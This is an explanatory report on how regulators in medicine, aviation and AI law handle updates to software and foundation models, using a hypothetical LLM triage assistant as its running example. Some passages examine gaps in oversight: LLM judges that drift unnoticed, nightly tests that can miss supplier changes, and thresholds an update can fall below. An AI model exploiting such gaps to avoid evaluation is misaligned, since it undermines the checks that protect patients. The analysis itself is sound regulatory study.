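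But monitoring results, too, apply only to the version that was monitored. Reviews of the triage assistant's conversations in March are evidence about the model it used in March, which the supplier has replaced by May. If clinicians need four weeks to collect and judge a sample, about 77,000 conversations take place before anyone sees the result, and the supplier replaces the version three weeks later. Some failures may never appear in the vendor's logs. The logs won't show that a patient who was told to rest at home had a heart attack that night, unless someone links them to hospital records.

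*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) observes that FDA's monitoring proposals may require new legal authority. Current quality rules call for renewed verification when a maker changes the design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. Lenz adds that FDA has offered a similar trade before, in guidance on weighing the benefits and risks of high-risk and new types of device, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to follow through.

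Substituting monitoring for pre-release tests is easiest to defend when a wrong answer does little harm and somebody notices it quickly. An assistant that explains how to prepare for a blood test might qualify. For the triage assistant, monitoring should supplement pre-release tests rather than replace them, because a missed emergency can be fatal and hard to detect.

The United Kingdom is moving in a similar direction. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of its AI Commission on health care, which include authorisation in stages and stronger monitoring after a product reaches the market.

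### What the comments asked for

By November 2026, FDA had received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, says they offer competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents both device makers and foundation model suppliers, filed its comment on the 19 October deadline. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk on two axes but says that companies and reviewers need objective criteria to place a device on them. It also opposes treating a product as riskier just because patients use it directly.

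The Chamber's main objection to the testing proposals is the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It wants FDA to test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to develop the standards with industry. It also asks for examples of when shadow deployment would provide enough evidence.

Tests of specific tasks would suit a device whose model changes often, because the vendor could repeat them after every update and compare the results. But they could miss important changes in how the device behaves outside those tasks. For example, a test of how well it recognises emergencies wouldn't reveal that a new model had become worse at refusing requests for prescription drugs. The vendor would also need tests of what the device must not do.

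FDA does not appear to have issued draft guidance following the discussion paper by late November 2026. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper was meant to inform future guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. In the years between its 2019 paper on AI devices and the guidance that followed, FDA set policy through decisions on individual products.

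### UpDoc, an insulin app with a narrow role for the model

In one such decision, FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, on 23 December 2025 (K253281). The company announced the clearance six months later. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), it described UpDoc as the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models.

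That description comes from the company. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* does not mention a language model. It describes a "Conversation Service" that talks to patients and a separate "Clinical Service", and FDA's database lists the product as a drug dose calculator. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

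A doctor first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad, and the app applies the doctor's rule. By default, it can't change a dose by more than 20% at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

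UpDoc's maker had to show that the app was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator that patients used through a keypad. The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests but no clinical study. FDA also cleared a change control plan, which covers default values, new insulin products, dosing options, the user interface and new ways to enter data. Every change must pass all regression tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose.

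None of the listed changes replaces the language model. In the summary attached to the clearance letter from FDA (2025), UpDoc's maker says it will assess whether each change outside the plan needs a new submission. The public record therefore doesn't show how FDA would treat an update by the model's supplier.

A fixed protocol limits what a new model can do, but it still depends on the data the model passes to it. Suppose a patient says a reading was "one-fifteen" and an updated model records 150. The algorithm would work correctly but calculate the dose for 150 instead of 115. The 20% limit would contain some of the harm, and the app could reduce the risk further by asking the patient to confirm the number on screen.

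This design would help the triage assistant less. The vendor could write a fixed rule that alerts a nurse whenever the model records chest pain. But a patient having a heart attack may complain of indigestion, and the rule works only if the model recognises what the patient is describing. In UpDoc, the model mostly has to record facts accurately, but in the triage assistant it has to interpret them, which no fixed rule can do.

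### Pinned versions, notice and repeated tests

Pinning the model gives the vendor time to test a replacement, but only until the supplier withdraws the old version. The supplier's notice may be shorter than FDA's review. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc after receiving the application. If replacing the model required a new 510(k) and the review took as long as UpDoc's, a vendor that applied on the day it received notice could still lose the old model 25 days before FDA's decision. Testing the replacement before applying would lengthen that gap. The vendor therefore has to start work on a successor long before any notice arrives, or have a way to run the service without the model.

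A supplier can also cut off access for other reasons. The Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) advises investors to check whether a supplier can restrict health care uses or end access after a change in law or policy. A hospital could ask its vendor the same questions.

A device maker can negotiate better terms than the supplier's standard ones. Hall Render suggests that device makers look at their rights to advance notice, fixed versions and audits, and plan for what happens if the service stops. With advance notice, a device maker knows that a change is coming, but not how it will affect patients. The notice requirement also covers only what the contract counts as an update. If the contract mentions only new weights, the supplier could adjust a safety filter without telling anyone. A small device maker may also lack the bargaining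 power to get better terms.

Repeated tests can catch changes that the supplier didn't announce. In 2024, Innolitics asked FDA whether running the same performance test every night would be enough to detect an unexpected change by a cloud supplier. For the triage assistant, a change made just after one night's test could affect about 2,700 conversations before the next test. The test would also detect the change only if it included the kind of case that had got worse.

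Grading the answers is a further problem because clinicians can't read thousands of conversations every night, so a vendor would probably use another language model as a judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) warns that the judge also becomes a new version when its supplier updates the underlying model, even if the product name stays the same. The paper cites an audit of three commercial AI tools that write medical notes, in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

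A vendor could therefore see its scores fall when the triage assistant hadn't changed, or stay level when the assistant had become worse. To check whether the judge has changed, the vendor can keep a set of conversations that clinicians have already graded and have the judge grade them at regular intervals. If the judge's grades change, the judge has changed, and the vendor can't rely on its latest scores for the assistant until it recalibrates the judge.

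## Approving a software change to a certified aircraft

When a supplier replaces the model behind the triage assistant, the vendor can do little except test the whole product again. An aircraft manufacturer that changes its flight software can work out which parts the change affects and which earlier results still hold, because it keeps records that link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This works because people wrote the software to meet those requirements, so it does not work for a model that has learned its behaviour from data.

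An aviation authority approves the design of an aircraft by issuing a type certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. A company that wants to change a certified design must determine how serious the change is, who may approve it, and whether the changed aircraft must meet newer safety requirements than the original did.

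### Minor or major

The US rule, 14 CFR 21.93 (in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*), classifies a change as minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects the aircraft's airworthiness. Every other change is major. EASA uses almost the same definition in point 21.A.91, but also considers effects on the environment and on the data that crew training depends on.

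EASA's guidance lists signs that a change is major. One is that the company needs a method of showing compliance that EASA hasn't previously accepted for that kind of change. Another is that the company must reassess a considerable part of the original evidence. The classification therefore depends partly on how much of that evidence remains valid, as well as on how the change could affect the aircraft.

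Software has its own criteria, which use assurance levels from A (the most demanding) to E. They apply when a failure could have at least a "major" effect on the flight. In that case, a change to the executable code of Level A or B software counts as major unless it only changes a parameter within a range the company has already verified. A change to Level C code is major if it alters the code deeply, such as when the software is re-engineered for a new processor.

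### Who may approve the change

In the United States, according to the FAA, the company that holds the type certificate must classify the change as minor or major. It can approve a minor change using a method the FAA accepts, before sending the FAA any data. For a major change, it must supply the data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements, and sign a statement that they do.

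In the EU, either EASA or a design organisation that EASA has approved can classify and approve a minor change. These organisations can also approve certain major changes if their terms of approval allow it. The organisation keeps the evidence, and EASA can ask for it during its regular surveillance.

EASA examines an organisation before authorising it to make a class of decisions itself. An American device maker that records a change in a note to its own file also makes the decision itself, but without that prior examination. Under a predetermined change control plan, FDA authorises a list of changes instead of a class of decisions. FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), since superseded, described an arrangement for software similar to EASA's. FAA could approve a company's procedure for classifying software changes, and the company then had to follow that procedure every time or get FAA's agreement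 to depart from it.

This arrangement could keep pace with frequent releases because the regulator doesn't review each one. But the company needs a reliable way to tell what a change affects, and the triage vendor doesn't have one for a new model.

Under EASA's guidance, approval of a major change covers only the aircraft configurations that the company considered in its evidence, so it doesn't cover any that EASA certifies later.

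### Whether newer requirements apply

Safety requirements become stricter over the decades an aircraft type stays in production. Under section 21.101, a changed aircraft must in principle meet the requirements in force when the company applies for the change. The company may use older requirements for areas the change doesn't affect, for changes the authority finds "not significant", or where meeting the newer requirements would be impractical or add little safety.

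AIA (2022), the trade association of US aerospace manufacturers, sums up the result as four classes of change.

| Class | When it applies | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on airworthiness | The company can usually keep the original requirements |
| Major, not significant | An appreciable effect, but the basic design and the original assumptions still hold | The company may use earlier requirements |
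| Major, significant | For example, the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold | The latest requirements apply to affected areas, with some exceptions |
| Substantial | The authority must investigate almost everything again | The company needs a new type certificate |

A manufacturer can't avoid the higher classes by changing the aircraft in small steps. In EASA's example, a manufacturer proposes a 5% increase in weight after earlier increases of 3% and 4%. EASA would consider the whole increase of about 12%, unless the manufacturer had met updated requirements for that part of the design in the meantime. FDA applies a similar rule, comparing a changed device with the one it last cleared.

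EASA's *Annex I to ED Decision 2017/024/R* (2017) explains that a change is substantial when most of the existing evidence doesn't apply to the new product and the company can't use its earlier methods to argue that the new product is similar to the old one. A new foundation model comes close to meeting this definition, because the triage vendor has no basis for calling it similar to the old model before testing both.

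Aviation also allows far more time for changes. An application to change a large airliner stays valid for five years, and the assistant's supplier would replace its model about 37 times in that period.

### What DO-178C requires

Most companies show that their flight software is acceptable by following DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same standard as ED-12C. The FAA recognises the standard as one acceptable way to comply, though not the only one, in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). EASA does the same in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017).

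Before writing any code, engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft if the function failed or worked incorrectly. The worst credible effect determines the software's level, which determines how many of the standard's objectives the company must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 71 | Every statement and decision, and each condition's separate effect |
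| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 69 | Every statement and both outcomes of each decision |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Many of the objectives concern traceability. The company breaks each system requirement into high-level software requirements, breaks those into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and records which code implements each one. It also links each requirement to its tests. An engineer can then trace a requirement to its code, or a line of code to the requirement it implements.

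Engineers use structural coverage to check the links between the requirements and the code. They write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose and shouldn't be there.

Suppose the software must open an engine's thrust reverser, which slows the aircraft after landing, only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. To cover both outcomes of this decision, an engineer could run two tests on the ground, one with the lever pulled and one without. Both would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the "on the ground" condition, and the reverser could then open in flight. Level A requires tests that show the separate effect of each condition, so the engineer would have to add a test with the lever pulled in the air, which would expose the mistake.

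This takes at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n independent conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

### Why software gets a level instead of a failure rate

Safety engineers use probabilities to assess physical parts. They expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and they can reach such figures by combining parts. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent pumps will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

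This calculation doesn't work for software, which fails because its designers handled a situation wrongly, not because it wears out. Two computers running the same program will fail together in that situation, so a second copy gives no protection against the error. Nobody knows how often the aircraft will encounter situations that expose an undiscovered mistake, and no practical amount of testing could show that this happens less than once in a billion hours.

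DO-178C therefore regulates how carefully people build and check the software. It states that a software level doesn't imply a failure rate, so a safety engineer can't use "Level A" in a calculation to mean one failure in a billion hours.

Nobody can say how many failures the extra work at Level A prevents. The levels also protect mostly against code that departs from its requirements. Software can meet all 71 objectives and still crash the aircraft if a requirement is itself dangerous.

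### Change impact analysis

When a company modifies approved software, both authorities expect a change impact analysis. Engineers trace the change to every part and safety claim it could affect to determine what they must verify again.

FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( )* (2017) says that the analysis of a software change should start from a named earlier release. It should then cover changes to requirements, code, hardware, configuration data and development tools, as well as unmodified parts that the change affects. The 2003 order divided the work into ten analyses, including analyses of how data and control pass between parts of the program, whether enough memory and processing time remain, and whether the barriers separating critical functions from others are intact.

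Code that the engineers neither changed nor found to be affected keeps its earlier approval. Years of use without trouble add support, because they make it less likely that serious errors remain. The FAA also expects a company to check old software for safety problems in service before reusing it, and the company must plan how to fix any it finds.

Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* describes a similar procedure in the standard for whole aircraft systems. Engineers label each element as new, modified, affected, or unmodified and unaffected, and the label determines what work the element needs.

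### One small change, step by step

Suppose an airliner's fuel computer warns the pilots when the fuel in the left and right wings differs by more than 500 kg for five seconds. Fuel sloshes in turns and sets off false warnings, so the manufacturer wants to lengthen the delay to 30 seconds. The software is Level C.

1. **Requirements.** The engineers change the delay in the high-level requirement. The trace leads to one low-level requirement, under which the computer compares the tanks ten times a second and counts the consecutive readings above the limit. The count must now reach 300 instead of 50.
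2. **Code.** The trace leads to a single function, where 50 has to become 300. The function stores its count in eight bits, which can hold no number above 255. After 255 the count would return to zero, so the warning would never appear. The engineers have to enlarge the counter as well.
3. **Data flow.** Another function, which pumps fuel across to even out the tanks, starts when the warning does. Nobody has touched its code, but it will now start 25 seconds later. If a tank were leaking 2 kg a second, the difference would reach 560 kg before pumping began, instead of 510 kg. The engineers check that the aircraft can still fly safely with that imbalance.
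4. **Memory and timing.** The larger counter needs one more byte. The 2003 order treated less than 5% of spare memory, or less than 10% of spare processing time, as a possible safety problem. One byte is unlikely to matter unless the computer is almost full.
5. **Tests.** The full suite has 1,200 tests. The engineers rewrite the three that check the five-second delay, and re-run 40 that cover the pumping function and the warning display. The other 1,157 results still stand.

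A company with automated tests might run all 1,200 overnight anyway. The analysis saves more on work that people have to repeat, such as design reviews, coverage analysis and test flights.

The change may still count as major. EASA treats a change as major if it affects the interface between pilot and system and a failure could have a major effect. A warning that comes later arguably affects that interface. The trace shows which parts of the software a change affects, but the engineers still have to judge how much harm it could do there.

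The analysis would also have been much larger if the team had switched to a new compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. A new compiler can change the instructions for every function, even if its source code hasn't changed. The engineers could still trace each requirement to its source code, but they would have less reason to rely on the old test results.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

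A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. MCAS was doing what its requirements specified, so tests of the code against those requirements couldn't have revealed the danger.

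Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

MCAS was originally meant for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original, and removed the g-force condition. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS, which could activate again after the pilots had countered it.

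Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, and it kept that rating after the change. The rating relied on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the movement. In its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded that incorrect assumptions about the pilots' response had made relying on a single sensor seem acceptable.

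In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had tested those assumptions. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. The test pilots therefore didn't face the shaking control column and conflicting instrument warnings that the accident crews had to interpret at the same time.

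The FAA wasn't fully informed about MCAS either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, reported in 2019 that the certification documents hadn't presented MCAS as a complete function and hadn't been kept up to date with its design. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the 2016 change but key certification engineers did not.

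These findings point to a failure to reopen the safety assessment. An impact analysis has to cover the hazards and assumptions that set the changed function's rating, as well as the code. The fourfold increase in how far MCAS could move the stabiliser should have prompted a reassessment of what would happen if MCAS acted wrongly.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gave more weight to incentives in its 2020 report. It described commercial pressure on Boeing's staff and conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. The committee also published the minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff noted that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification and training work. A better analysis method wouldn't remove that incentive, so there is reason for caution about any scheme in which the company that wants a quick release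 also decides how serious its change is.

Congress responded in 2020 with a law requiring airliner manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including safety assessments of systems that act on the flight controls without a command from the crew.

The triage assistant could gain authority in a similar way, without any new software, if the hospital stopped having a nurse review cases where the assistant advises patients to stay home.

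### Where machine learning breaks the method

In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI, which presented its work to the FAA in August 2025. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), people can't directly understand a machine-learning model's complex design, and the detailed design that the machine produces can't be traced directly to the function's purpose.

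An engineer could trace the number 50 in the fuel computer to the requirement it came from. No weight in a neural network corresponds to a requirement in this way. Structural coverage is also of little use, because a simple network runs nearly the same instructions for every input. A single test could execute every statement and show almost nothing about how the network handles other inputs.

In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean proposed a replacement for part of the trace. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes it as a W-shaped process. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and verification up the right. The W adds a second V for learning. The company specifies and collects data, trains the model, and evaluates it on data kept apart from training. It then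 puts the model on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again, because the move can alter its performance.

*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, gives a worked example of a hypothetical system on a tanker aircraft. A neural network uses a camera image to find the aircraft that has come to refuel. The system must work in both clear and cloudy skies. The engineers refine this requirement into four lighting conditions, from cloudy morning to sunny afternoon, and require each condition to make up a quarter of the images in the main datasets. Other requirements set a minimum accuracy and limit the system to the F-15 and F-16.

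The trace now leads from a requirement to the data and then to a measured result, without passing through the model. It is still useful, because a reviewer can check whether the data includes the cloudy mornings.

Suppose the manufacturer wants the network to detect a third type of aircraft. The trace shows which requirements and datasets have to change. The engineers then retrain the network, which can alter every weight and may unintentionally make it worse at finding an F-15 on a cloudy morning. They cannot justify labelling any of the network's behaviour "unaffected", so they have to repeat all of its tests. Only the ordinary code around the network, which resizes the images and converts the coordinates, could keep its earlier test results, provided the network's inputs and outputs have the same form as before.

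Engineers can limit retraining by freezing most of the weights and training a small added part. Training then alters fewer weights, but if every answer passes through the added part, any answer can still change.

### ED-324 and its limits

The joint committee's main product will be a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to the draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025, the first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The model must also be non-adaptive, meaning it doesn't keep learning in service. In aircraft, the standard applies only up to Level C, so a company can't use it if the safety assessment calls for Level A or B. The committee set this limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology.

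The committee describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance at set thresholds and which errors are acceptable. Under the draft, a company would therefore measure how often its model is wrong, which DO-178C doesn't require for conventional software. This approach is easier to defend at Level C, where a single failure shouldn't cause a disaster, than at Level A, where the acceptable error rate would be too low to measure.

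The first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists ED-324 as a draft and gives a later target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and example uses are due by the end of June 2027, along with a study of what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

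EASA is writing its own rules in parallel, under project RMT.0742. According to de Cacqueray and colleagues, EASA would first set out a general framework for trustworthy AI, with detailed specifications rather than hard law, and then adapt the existing rules for each area of aviation. EASA released a first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, for comment in November 2025. Its earlier guidance, a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, covers models that the company trains and then freezes before approval.

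### How the existing rules would treat a retrained model

If the approval covers a frozen model, a retrained model is a changed design and has to go through the ordinary classification. A company might argue that weights are parameters because they are numbers that a program reads, so new weights fall under EASA's exception for parameter changes in Level A and B software.

The argument is weak because the exception covers only values within a range that the company has already verified. Engineers can verify a warning delay anywhere between 5 and 30 seconds by testing a few values, but they can't verify millions of weights this way because the effect of each weight depends on all the others.

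At Level C, retraining would be a major change if it changed the code "deeply". EASA's example of a deep change is re-engineering software for a new processor, which may not alter its intended behaviour. Retraining usually aims to change behaviour, so it seems at least as deep. For the first few products, the company would probably also need methods of showing compliance that EASA hasn't accepted before, which by itself points to a major change.

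An aircraft manufacturer could still improve a model by collecting data for a year, retraining once, repeating the full set of tests and applying for approval of a major change. It can work at that pace because it decides when its model changes.

The triage vendor doesn't, and its model would also fall outside the new standard, because the first issue doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which suppliers usually use in training large language models. A missed heart attack can kill a patient, and aviation classes a failure that could kill a few people as "hazardous", which calls for Level B.

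## When AI laws and developers' own policies require a fresh evaluation

AI-specific rules make the triage vendor responsible for the finished system and the supplier responsible for the model inside it. The two companies face different thresholds for when a change needs a new assessment, and an update can fall below all of them.

The European Union's rules for finished systems most resemble the approvals used in medicine and aviation. American state laws mostly require developers to publish their safety assessments. How much testing a new model gets still depends largely on developers' own policies.

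### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

A company that sells a high-risk AI system under its own name in the EU (the "provider") must assess it again after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that either alters the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the AI Act's requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

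The law then treats the modified system as a new one. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. That helps a vendor that changes a nurse-alert function, but not one that installs new model weights and can't say which aspects are unaffected.

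The provider is the first to decide whether a change is substantial. If it decides that the change is not substantial, it can release the update without a new assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley note that the provider must still record the change in its technical documentation and monitor the system in use.

The Act leaves some doubt about how much the provider needs to know about a change's effects. Article 3 covers a change that affects compliance, while *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to one that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. A new foundation model clearly may affect the triage assistant's accuracy, but the vendor won't know whether it does until it runs tests. Under Article 3's narrower wording, a vendor that tests little could honestly report no effect on compliance.

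CERRE considers a company that sells software for ranking job applicants and then replaces the underlying model with a newer version that significantly changes the software's accuracy. It concludes that whether the software needs a fresh assessment depends on whether the first one anticipated such a change. Its other examples are just as hard to classify. In one, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to lower the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted, which changes the risks without changing the code or the training data.

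A customer that makes a substantial modification to an AI system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. If a hospital used a settings page to make nurse alerts harder to trigger, it might have to arrange a new conformity assessment itself.

### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) exempts certain changes to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. The provider must have determined the changes in advance, assessed them in the first conformity assessment and documented them. This exemption resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan.

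The exemption doesn't obviously cover a new model from a supplier. Recital 128 describes continued learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", but the triage vendor replaces one finished model with another. The vendor could instead rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned. It would argue that it had planned to replace the model every seven weeks and had specified the tests each replacement must pass.

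As with FDA's plans, it isn't yet clear whether specifying the tests would be enough. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the Commission was still preparing guidelines. CERRE proposes that the guidelines list changes that do and don't count, and include criteria such as a significant effect on bias or robustness.

A planned update can also cause problems in other systems that rely on the updated one. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses that estimate to recommend anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The first system's provider retrains it on data from more recent patients, as its update plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the other two systems were validated on the old scores. If an elderly patient's risk score falls, the ward system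 may wait longer before it raises an alarm, although nobody has modified that system. No provider has made a substantial modification, so no rule requires anyone to assess the three systems together.

Testing an update on real patients also falls under the Act, which exempts research and development before release but not tests in real-world conditions. High-risk systems can be tested this way through a separate legal route with its own conditions.

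### The dates after the 2026 amendments

These duties don't yet apply to high-risk systems. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
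| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine suppliers of general-purpose models, whose duties began a year earlier |
| 2 August 2027 | Suppliers must comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws |

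If the triage assistant is high-risk because it is a medical device, the August 2028 date would apply. However, the Act also lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, which could bring the date forward to December 2027.

A system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a new foundation model counts as a significant change, the triage vendor would lose this exemption the first time it replaced the model, at most seven weeks after the date. Otherwise, the vendor could keep replacing the model for years without ever completing a conformity assessment under the Act.

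### When a changed model becomes a new model

The Act has separate duties for suppliers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define such a model very broadly. Its lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the initial training that builds its general abilities from a huge body of data, and includes any further development by the supplier, even after release.

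Two versions with different weights and names can count as one model under EU law. The supplier must keep the model's documentation up to date. If the model is among the most advanced, the supplier must also continuously assess "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety or society. The guidelines suggest more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions, but don't require one for every new version.

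Another company that modifies the model can become its provider. The Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original:

C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed number instead. For a model with systemic risk that number is 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

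Few companies will reach the one-third threshold. Suppose the supplier trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The triage vendor then fine-tunes it on the 134,000 conversations that took place under the last version. At 1,500 tokens each, they total about 200 million tokens, or 0.0013% of the original amount. If each token takes the same computation as before, the vendor would need about 3.3 billion conversations to reach a third of the original computation, and the hospital would take about 3,300 years to collect them.

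The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Even a company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification. The threshold determines only who has the duties of a *model* provider. If the triage vendor's fine-tuning made the assistant less accurate, it could be a substantial modification of the *system* even if it fell far below the threshold.

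### Updating the supplier's safety report

The safety chapter of a voluntary EU code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets more detailed rules for the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate a model throughout its life. Before release, they send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider the model's systemic risks acceptable.

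A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. For example, further training might have made the model more capable, customers might have started using it differently, or a serious incident might have occurred. If a deliberate change to the model calls for an update, the signatory must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also update reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

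The supplier initially decides whether a change is material. After a smaller change, the report can remain out of date until the six-month update. At one release every 49 days, three or four versions could appear in six months.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part.

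The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification qualifies. Two companies could therefore make the same change and reach different answers, each following its own framework. A version below the developer's threshold needs no new transparency report, but the developer must still follow its framework and report serious safety incidents.

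SB 53 also covers a narrower range of harms than a hospital would worry about. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. If a model missed 60 heart attacks a year in 60 separate conversations, those failures wouldn't meet that definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach more closely, but it has a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, at 72 hours. A developer would probably use the same test of substantial modification for both states.

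Illinois's SB 315 instead provides for annual audits from 2028, so the review doesn't depend on how the developer classifies an update. But a supplier that releases a version every 49 days will release seven or eight between audits. If the auditor tested only the version in use that day, the results would apply to about 13% of the triage assistant's conversations that year.

An annual audit is better suited to checking the developer's decisions. Suppose a developer judged seven updates too small for a full evaluation and was wrong about one. An auditor who examined two of those decisions at random would have a 29% chance of picking the mistaken one. Examining all seven files would take longer, but probably far less time than testing seven models. The auditor would still find the mistake only months after the model reached customers, who may be using another version by then.

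### What the developers' own policies require

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.1 too small an update to need a full evaluation. It released the model on 5 August 2025, 75 days after Opus 4. The Responsible Scaling Policy then in force required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model qualified if its gain on automated tests was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective computation, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. It also qualified if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated since the last full assessment.

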